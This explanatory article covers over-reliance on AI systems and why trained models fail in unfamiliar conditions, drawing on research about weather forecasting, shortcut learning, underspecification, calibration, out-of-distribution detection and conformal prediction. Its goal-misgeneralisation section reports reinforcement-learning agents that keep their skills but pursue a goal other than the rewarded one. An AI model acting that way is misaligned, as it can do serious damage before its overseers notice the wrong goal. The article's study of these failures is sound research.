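# Over-reliance on AI systems and how they perform in unfamiliar conditions

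## What over-reliance and unfamiliar conditions are

Over-reliance on an AI system means accepting its output when it is wrong, or depending on it more than its reliability in that case warrants. Unfamiliar conditions are circumstances unlike those in which developers trained or tested the system. Psychologists and engineers studied over-reliance long before current AI, often among pilots and plant operators. Machine-learning researchers study how models fail on data unlike their training data. The two problems can occur together in practice, because people come to rely on a system while it works well and may keep relying on it when conditions change.

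Suppose a weather forecaster has used an AI model for two years. On ordinary days its temperature forecasts are close, often closer than those of older models that compute the physics of the atmosphere. But on a day hotter than any on record at that place, the AI forecast is several degrees too cool. If the forecaster passes it on, the heat warning goes out late or not at all. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all days of 2020, most of the AI models had smaller temperature errors than HRES. On record-breaking days, HRES had the smaller errors at almost every lead time (the gap between issuing a forecast and the hour it is for), and the AI models underestimated record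 heat by more when the old record was exceeded by more.

A forecaster with a newer model might fare better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested two AI systems that each produce an ensemble, a set of several dozen forecasts that shows the range of likely temperatures. Both beat the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on record heat in 2022. Between 39 and 45% of that year's records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for the better AI system. Wessel and colleagues also object that the earlier study compared unlike forecasts, though they do not rule out that AI models have trouble beyond their training data. So whether the forecaster relies too much on a model depends on which model it is and what else the forecaster can consult.

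### Four outcomes of taking advice

Advice from an AI system can be right or wrong, and the person receiving it can accept or reject it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each of the four combinations occurred in an experiment on used-car prices. Participants saw a car's photographs, specifications and asking price beside advice from the language model GPT-5.1, and judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right in three cases out of four. The percentages below are shares of all decisions by the 60 people who saw only the overall advice.

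| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance (50.8%) | Under-reliance (24.2%) |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance (14.1%) | Appropriate reliance (10.9%) |

Under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a correct output, was the more common mistake here in total, but only because more of the advice was right than wrong. Participants accepted about 56% of the wrong advice and rejected about 32% of the right advice, so over-reliance had the higher rate. They judged 62% of the prices correctly, and would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice.

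Accuracy is a poor guide to whether reliance is appropriate. Another group of 60 saw the same advice with explanations and with separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. They did better, at 67%, and they also accepted more of the wrong advice. Mostly they just agreed with the AI more often, which pays when the AI is right three times out of four. On the rates in the two groups, the fuller display stops helping once the AI is right in less than about 47% of cases. (The rise in accepted errors is the shakier of the two changes, since only a quarter of the decisions involved wrong advice.)

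The table leaves out what the person would have decided alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that use the simple scheme and ten that use a stricter one. Under the stricter scheme, people answer first, then see the AI's advice and may revise, and over-reliance means changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Cases where the AI confirms an answer that was already wrong do not count. This definition produces different figures. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams with AI helpers, the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

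All of these measures concern what people do. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) separate reliance from trust in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* because people can also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they feel about it.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by results. Suppose an AI recommends approving two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. The table counts approving the first as appropriate reliance and approving the second as over-reliance, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. The definition at the head of this section covers both readings, because a wrong output does damage even when accepting it was sensible, and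 a careless decision is still careless when it turns out well.

In their example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can err on snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers often override it there. Relying on the camera is reasonable in general but not in snow. The difficulty is that the photographer has to know snow is a bad case, and for many AI systems nobody has a full list of the bad cases.

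### Automation bias, complacency and deskilling

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on the absence of a warning from it, over other available evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the UK Post Office, where faulty accounting software (not AI) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The people in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty.

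Complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving system and wrote in an email that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. Some deskilling is harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues note that slower mental arithmetic is a minor loss, given that calculators are highly reliable and replace one narrow skill. They argue that language models are different because people use them for writing, reasoning and judgement, which the models do less reliably and which many other skills depend on.

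The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists automation bias and weakened critical thinking among the risks to human autonomy, which is a person's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. On automation bias, it cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. The evidence on critical thinking is thinner, and the report describes this research as nascent. One of the cited studies, with 666 participants, links heavier use of AI tools to lower scores on a self-assessment, but the link cannot show which caused which.

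### Training data and the meanings of "new"

To train a model, a developer collects examples, such as the state of the atmosphere at one hour paired with its state a few hours later. The model predicts the later state from the earlier one, then a procedure measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. This repeats many times. The developer then tests the model on examples held back from training, usually from the same source as the training examples. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) observes that nearly all modern AI broadly works this way, learning from data. For a chatbot, the examples are largely text, images and code.

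The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases those examples came from. For the weather models in the study by Zhang and colleagues, it was the world's weather from 1979 to 2017. Sebastian Engelke, who co-wrote the study, told Carbon Brief that such models are "relatively constrained to the range of this dataset" (*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Predicting beyond that range is called extrapolation.

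Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it meets in use. A change in how often each kind of case appears is enough. For example, a system might be right on 99% of common cases and 50% of odd ones, with odd cases making up 1% of its training data. On a test drawn from the same data, it scores about 98.5%. If odd cases make up 20% of what it handles in use, its accuracy drops to about 89%, even though the system hasn't changed. An out-of-distribution input is one that is rare in the training distribution or absent from it.

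A system could in principle warn its users about unfamiliar inputs by lowering its stated confidence. How much users can trust this warning depends on the system's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of extreme heat on each of a hundred days, about thirty of those days should be extremely hot.

Conditions can be new in at least three senses. They can be new to the user, as when a junior doctor meets a disease described in thousands of published case reports. AI may be most useful there, because only the doctor lacks experience of the disease. Conditions can also be absent from the training data but well known to people, such as a hospital's own rules for admitting patients. Finally, they can be unprecedented, like a heatwave hotter than any on record, so that neither the user's experience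 nor the training data includes a direct example. "Unfamiliar conditions" are any conditions unlike those a system was trained and tested on, whether or not people have met them before.

AI weather models don't always fail on unprecedented events. GraphCast predicted Dubai's 2024 rainfall well, even though it was unprecedented there. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a model may cope with a new event if it resembles past extremes in other regions. Whether an event counts as a record also depends on the dataset. Wessel and colleagues found that two standard estimates of the world's actual weather in 2022 contained 622,799 and 795,818 cases of record heat, where a case is one grid square at one hour. Only 317,268 cases appeared in both. These records are for a particular place and time of year, and go back only to 1979, so many are much less dramatic than "the hottest day ever".

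### Structured tasks and the cost of dependence

A structured task has ample data, stable rules, a clear goal and quick feedback. The UN panel reports that AI built for a specific task brings measurable benefits where the task is well defined, the data exist and institutions can introduce it deliberately. Screening card payments for fraud is structured, because a bank has millions of past payments to learn from and soon hears from customers about its mistakes. Preventing a banking crisis is much less so, because supervisors have few past crises to study, the rules change after each one, and there is no clear sign of success. Unfamiliar conditions can still arise in structured tasks. For example, temperature forecasting is about as structured as a task can be, since forecasts can be checked every day, but forecasters still encounter record heat.

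The concern that joins these subjects is a claim in two parts: success on structured tasks breeds dependence, and dependence costs most in unfamiliar conditions. Lisanne Bainbridge argued something close to it in 1983 about operators of automated industrial plants. The second part becomes easier to examine as a product:

expected harm from over-reliance = chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the person accepts a wrong output × harm done by the error

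In the used-car experiment, the first two terms, the AI's error rate and the rate at which people accepted its wrong advice, were 0.25 and about 0.56, which gives the 14% in the table. If the error rate doubled and people kept accepting wrong advice at the same rate, that share would double too. People may also accept wrong advice more often if they have stopped checking or lost the skill to check. Harm can grow as well. Zhang and colleagues point out that damage tends to be greatest when an event far exceeds earlier records, because people prepare for what they have seen in recent decades.

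Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They found that cases of over-reliance increased between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and made up a sustained share of all reported incidents. The database cannot show whether reliance has become riskier, because it does not record how often people relied on a system and came to no harm.

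Either part of the claim could be wrong. People might notice that a day is unusual and check the AI's output more carefully. The fallback, meaning the person, rule or second system that takes over when the AI cannot cope, might also do worse than the AI. For example, a forecaster who had switched from the AI ensembles to the raw physics-based one in 2022 would have missed more of that year's record heat.

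## Why trained models make errors outside their training data

Training reduces a model's average error on cases from one source, and the held-out test measures its average error on other cases from the same source. Neither covers inputs that the source never produces, so a model can pass its tests and still give wildly wrong answers to those inputs.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

A model with two adjustable numbers can show why trained models make errors outside their training data. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², the training examples are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, and the model has to be a straight line, y = ax + b. Training finds the a and b that minimize the average squared error. The best slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12 on this interval, so a = 1. The best line also passes through the average point, where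 x = 1/2 and y = 1/3, so b = −1/6.

| x | True value (x²) | Prediction (x − 1/6) | Size of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.83 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.83 | 6.17 |

Between x = 0 and x = 1, the line is off by at most 1/6 and accounts for about 94% of the variation in y. At x = 3, its error is 37 times that maximum. A held-out test on examples from 0 to 1 would not reveal this error. More examples from that range wouldn't reduce it either, because this line is already the best fit to an unlimited number of them.

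A more flexible model removes this difficulty but creates another. If the model can represent any curve, training may find y = x² exactly and predict 9 at x = 3, or it may find a curve that follows x² up to x = 1 and then stays flat, which predicts 1. Both curves have zero error on every training and held-out example, so the data can't distinguish between them. The result depends on the model's inductive bias, meaning all the assumptions that come with the developer's choice of model and training procedure.

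### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers sort distribution shifts by which part of the relationship between inputs and right answers has changed.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The contrast and brightness are different, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. Using the straight line at x = 3 also involves a covariate shift, because y = x² still holds there. So does using a weather model on a record-breaking day, because the physics hasn't changed.

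In a label shift, the frequency of each correct answer changes, but cases with the same answer look the same as before. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. Suppose pneumonia looks identical in both places, and a scan has a 50% chance of showing pneumonia at Mount Sinai. By Bayes' rule, the same scan would have about a 2% chance in Indiana. A model trained only on Mount Sinai scans would therefore raise many false alarms in Indiana.

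In a concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. For example, the people whose email trained a spam filter may consider a shop's weekly newsletter spam, while the filter's next user may want it.

Real changes often mix these types, and the distinction becomes unclear for wholly new inputs. If training included no cases of some kind, there is no old rule for those cases to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the training and test inputs cover different ranges. The paper offers a replacement that researchers can estimate from samples.

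Reweighting the training data corrects some covariate shifts. The developer gives each example a weight equal to the frequency of its kind in use divided by its frequency in training. If odd cases make up 1% of the training data and 20% of the cases in use, each odd example counts 20 times and each common one about 0.8 times. In the straight-line example, if the model will be used only on values between 0.8 and 1, the developer can give all other examples a weight of zero. Training then yields y = 1.8x − 0.807, and the largest error in that range falls from 0.167 to less than 0.007.

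Reweighting cannot help at x = 3, because no training example has that value and the ratio's denominator would be zero. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a dataset that contains no women, where no weighting of the men's records can make up for their absence. Very rare cases cause a milder problem. A handful of examples receive enormous weights, and the model can become overly sensitive to a single one of them, according to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017). In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) extended reweighting to cases outside the training data's coverage, but their method still needs some examples of those cases.

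### A ceiling on the error after a shift

The best-known theoretical result on this subject comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the training distribution the source and the distribution in use the target, and consider models that answer yes or no. For any model of a given type:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

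The source error is the share of cases the model gets wrong on the training distribution. The divergence measures how differently models of this type can behave on source and target inputs. Any two such models disagree with each other on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and half the divergence is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. Developers can estimate the divergence without knowing the right answers because it depends only on the inputs. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint model, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model of this type could achieve.

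The bound follows from three inequalities. Our model's target error is at most the best joint model's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on source inputs plus half the divergence. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. With a source error of 2%, a half-divergence of 10 percentage points and a λ of 3%, the target error is at most 15%.

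This is an upper limit on the average error. The true error may be far lower, and a model within the limit may still be wrong about every member of some small group. Nobody can calculate λ without correct answers for the new cases, which are usually missing. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small in the situations of interest. When it is large, a model with a low source error must have a high target error, because no model's two errors can add up to less than λ. If two groups of email users disagree so much about spam that λ is 40%, a filter that errs on 2% of one group's mail must err on at least 38% of the other's.

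For flexible models, the bound on error is often too high to be useful. If the new inputs don't overlap with the old ones, a flexible type of model will include two models that agree on every old input and disagree on every new one. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. Estimating the divergence from samples adds an allowance that grows with the model type's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million inputs from each distribution, the allowance alone is about 0.68. The theorem is therefore useful for identifying what matters, but rarely for certifying that a large neural network is safe to use somewhere new.

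### Shortcut learning

A model may perform well on data like its training data by relying on the wrong feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ. It gives the example of a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer depended on the object, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned positions rather than shapes. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position, and counting white pixels would also have worked because the moons were smaller.

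The X-ray study by Zech and colleagues found the same thing in a task where errors are more serious. They scored models by the chance that a scan with pneumonia ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on scans from both Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.931 on new scans from those two sources and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Pneumonia was nearly thirty times as common in the Mount Sinai scans as in the NIH ones, so a rule that ranked scans by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined test. Networks could also identify the hospital system from the image in more than 99.9% of cases.

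To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, the researchers assembled training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources. When both sources had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well on the Indiana scans as on test scans from the training sources. When one source had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model's score on the training sources rose, but its Indiana score did not improve. The Indiana score of 0.815 is imprecise because those scans included only 39 cases of pneumonia (the confidence interval is 0.745 to 0.885). A developer who picked the model with the best score on the training sources would have picked the one that relied on the shortcut.

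A well-known example of a shortcut, image-recognition networks' reliance on texture rather than shape, is now disputed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, while 77.9% of those from ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, matched the texture. Retraining the same kind of network on photographs repainted in the styles of random artworks, which made texture useless as a clue, raised its share of shape answers from 22% to 81%.

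In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the original pictures had the misleading texture in the background too, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. They instead removed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the picture into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures. So the older networks did depend on narrower cues than people do, though "texture" was probably the wrong name for those cues. A ResNet-50 trained with an up-to-date recipe kept 62% on the shuffled pictures, which closed much of the gap with people.

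### Underspecification

Shortcuts are harder to manage because models from the same training procedure often take different ones, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere, like the two curves that agree up to x = 1.

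The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. In the standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they remain infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.1 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20. But about 6% of the population is infected at the peak if D = 5, compared with about 30% if D = 20. In their simulations, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of D at which the fitting procedure started. Epidemiologists resolve this by using outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

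The researchers then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

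The same thing happened with models for detecting diabetic eye disease. Ten models that differed only in their random starting point varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly the same calibration for the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration for the new one. A hospital that bought one of these models could not have known how well calibrated it was for the new camera type unless someone had tested it on that type.

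### Goal misgeneralisation

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

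In the video game CoinRun, an agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so going right earned the same reward as reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and its training did not show whether colour or shape mattered. When faced with a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

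This can happen even when the two goals don't coincide perfectly. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, agents still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless.

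"Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour. The CoinRun agent could also have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, though further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured "go right". Either way, the practical concern is that an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, whereas one that stops functioning in new surroundings does limited damage and is easy to spot.

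### Reasoning strategies that collapsed on altered tasks

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. The model writes out its working, a program checks the final answer, and correct answers make similar working more likely in future. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) tested whether a model trained this way learns general methods that carry over to new problems, using puzzles in which they could see the model's method.

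In each puzzle, the model received an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and had to find several inputs that would produce that output. One function replaces each digit with the difference between it and its neighbour. For the output 22, a solver can write |a − b| = 2 and read off 20, 31 and 42. The researchers call this derivation, as opposed to enumeration, which is guessing whole strings and checking them one at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 50,000 puzzles built from 18 functions, then tested it on functions it had not seen. The training puzzles had outputs of four to six digits and required two answers.

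On unseen functions in the familiar format, the model got about 91% right and used derivation 85% of the time. Accuracy stayed above 80% when puzzles asked for three to six answers. It fell to 6% on the largest change, where the functions made the string longer or shorter, which no training function did. In most failures, the model got stuck in a loop, trying digit after digit until it ran out of space.

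Pang and Wang trained a second model on an equal mixture of the original puzzles and puzzles with exactly one answer.

| | Original puzzles only | One-answer puzzles mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, familiar format | 91–92% | 91–92% |
| Accuracy, changed string length | 6.0% | 25.2% |
| Share of derivation, changed string length | 48.0% | 91.6% |

Two repeat runs gave similar results, and accuracy on the changed lengths averaged 5.3% and 21.7% across all three runs. The one-answer puzzles were no harder than the original ones and resembled the test less. Pang and Wang attribute the difference to the reward, which favours derivation more strongly when only one string is right because guessing almost never succeeds. Adding more many-answer functions made the training more varied without changing what it rewarded, and did not help.

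The change of strategy explains only part of the drop. The first model still used derivation in nearly half of its attempts on changed lengths, so most of those attempts must have failed as well. The second used it in nine out of ten attempts and still got three-quarters of the answers wrong, often through arithmetic errors. It is also unclear how far the result extends to stronger models. Pang and Wang chose their model because it was neither too weak nor too strong for the puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer model, reached 97.8% on the familiar format after only 20 training steps, and they left it out of the main study. They also cite work in which strategies learned by reinforcement learning did transfer to new problems. Their finding is a counterexample to the idea that a model will keep using a sound method it has learned when the task changes.

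### When broad training data solve the problem

Training on broader data can reduce these errors. If the data are broad enough, most cases that seem new to a user will resemble something in them, and the model won't have to extrapolate. For example, when the straight line is fitted to examples from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, the best fit is y = 4x − 2.67, which predicts 9.33 at x = 3, close to the true 9. But the same line predicts −2.67 at x = 0, where the answer is 0. A model must be flexible enough to fit all of the broader data, which is one reason developers increase the size of models and datasets together.

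Experimental results also support the reply. D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger network that had first been trained on 300 million images. It correctly classified 55.5% of the heavily pixelated photographs, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, and 52.0% of the photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, compared with 25.9%. Its accuracy on both sets was still well below its 86.2% on ordinary photographs, and the accuracy of copies with different random seeds still varied about nine times as much on the pixelated photographs as on the ordinary ones.

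The amount of training data matters less than whether the data distinguish the intended rule from other rules that also fit. Geirhos and colleagues argued in their 2020 paper that shortcuts don't disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because the same accidental correlations appear throughout it. A million more photographs of cows on grass would still leave grass as a good clue to cows. CoinRun's training levels varied widely in layout, but the coin was always at the right end, and the agent learned to go right. When 2% of the levels had the coin in a random place, agents went for the coin far more reliably. The variation doesn't have to cover every new case. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in it. However, someone has to identify an accidental correlation before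 they can vary the data to break it, and nobody knows all the accidental correlations in a large real dataset.

Broader training data doesn't help when the rule itself has changed, since more examples of the old rule only reinforce it. The remedy is to get new data quickly. Broader data also helps little in unprecedented conditions, unless something similar has happened elsewhere, as may have been the case with Dubai's rainfall in 2024. Otherwise, predictions have to rely on assumptions. A modeller who assumes that the curve is a parabola needs only three exact examples from between 0 and 1 to predict 9 at x = 3, and the equations in a physics-based weather model serve a similar purpose. But the assumption has to be true. If the real relationship levelled off after x = 1, the parabola would be off by 8, which is worse than the straight line.

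## Why these errors often come without a warning

A well-calibrated model would show lower confidence in unfamiliar conditions, so users would know that errors were more likely. But its confidence often stays high because it is based on the same training examples as its answers, and both are untested outside those examples.

### How scores become probabilities

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. A neural network computes a score for each category, which can be any number, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

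probability of category k = e^(score of k) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all categories

The probabilities always add up to 100%. If there are two categories, with scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 88%. The formula doesn't include a "none of these" option, so a network whose only categories are "cat" and "dog" has to divide 100% between them even when the picture is a chest X-ray.

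Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence can approach 100% on inputs unlike anything in training. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, a very common component that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for each category is a straight-line function of the input. The outermost regions extend to infinity. If you multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one of those regions, where one category's score rises steadily further above the rest.

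Suppose the gap between a network's two scores is 2x, and all the training examples lie between x = 0 and x = 1. Confidence is 88% at x = 1 and 99.8% at x = 3. At x = 10, far outside the training range, it is within about two parts in a billion of 100%. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides every score by the same constant, which the developer picks so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. With a constant of 2, confidence at x = 10 is still above 99.99%.

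This overconfidence comes from the design of the network. Hein and colleagues also analysed networks whose scores depend on distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, all the scores shrink to zero, so every category gets the same probability. Their overconfidence theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel brightness is limited. For images, they trained networks to give equal probabilities to pictures of noise, which also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category that dominates the others far from the training data.

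### Calibration under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of confidence estimates under distribution shift. They trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. To measure calibration error, they grouped predictions with similar confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. A group with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 20 points.

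| Method | Median error over the distortions | Error exceeded by a quarter of the distortions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 12.7 points | 28.8 points |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 points | 18.0 points |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 points | 11.0 points |

The ensemble, which averages the probabilities of networks that differ only in their random starting point, did best on most of the tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions and much less well for severe ones. On ad-click data, it gave worse probabilities than no correction when the data shifted.

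Good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to unfamiliar data. In one test, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in DNA from 60 other classes, which the networks could only misclassify. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. These networks are small and old, but the difficulty doesn't depend on size. Held-out data from a familiar source can't show how much to lower confidence on data from other sources, as with the eye-disease models and the new type of camera.

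### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Developers can add an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike the training data. The simplest design flags any input on which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. It misses every confident error, including the kind that Hein and colleagues describe. It also flags familiar but hard cases, such as a borderline tumour. *Trust Issues* (2020) concluded that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect out-of-distribution cases in tables of medical data.

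Another design measures how far an input is from the training examples, so developers must choose a measure of distance. If they compare pixels, a familiar street at night is very far from the same street at noon, while a scan showing an unknown disease may be close to a normal scan. They can instead compare the network's internal representations of the inputs, but a network may not represent features it never needed in training. For example, the network that learned to tell stars from moons by position could represent a comet at the top right the same way it represents a star.

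A detector can also run several models and flag the inputs on which they disagree. This works when the data allow the models to differ, as with the two curves that separate after x = 1, but it fails when they all make the same mistake. Ten straight lines fitted to the same stretch of y = x² would all be far too low beyond it, and their agreement would look like good evidence that they were right. Because all three designs examine only inputs and predictions, none can detect a pure concept shift, such as a new user's different idea of spam.

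In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no method can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. In their setting, a system trained only on known categories must sort new cases from those categories correctly and flag cases from any other. If an input could come from either group, even the ideal rule makes some errors, and no method can get close to that rule for every possible mixture of the two. The problem can remain even when the groups don't overlap at all.

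In a hypothetical case, two hospitals train identical detectors on the same scans, and both later receive scans with an odd grey band. At one hospital the band comes from a new machine and has no medical significance, while at the other it is a sign of a disease missing from the training categories. Because the detectors were trained identically, they give the same result, which is wrong at one of the hospitals.

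The theorem rules out a universal detector, but useful ones can exist. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under certain conditions, for example when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) notes that detectors work reasonably well in practice, and shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. This definition lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case, instead of requiring one amount that is enough for every case, so a developer who relies on it may not know whether they have collected enough.

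### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a range around each prediction, or a set of possible answers, with a guarantee of how often the truth falls inside. It works with any model. Suppose a model predicts temperatures, and the developer has 99 past cases not used in training. The developer computes an error score for each case, in this example the gap between the predicted and true temperatures, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The 90th score becomes the threshold. If it is 3 degrees, every future prediction gets a range of 3 degrees either way.

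The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true temperature lies within the range. This holds however good or bad the model is, though a bad model produces wide ranges.

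Conformal prediction assumes that old and new cases come from the same source, and a distribution shift breaks that assumption. Suppose the error scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.9 covers 90% of cases. If a shift spreads them evenly between 0 and 2, the same threshold covers only 0.9 ÷ 2, or 45%. The ranges are as narrow as before and still labeled "90%", but more than half of them now miss the correct answer. A threshold of 1.8 would restore the coverage, but the developer can't know that without correct answers for some of the new cases. Reweighting the old cases can help with a covariate shift, but only if some of them resemble the new ones.

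Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all cases. If odd cases make up 1% of the total and the range misses all of them, it can still meet the guarantee by covering 90.9% of the common cases.

### When language models decline to answer

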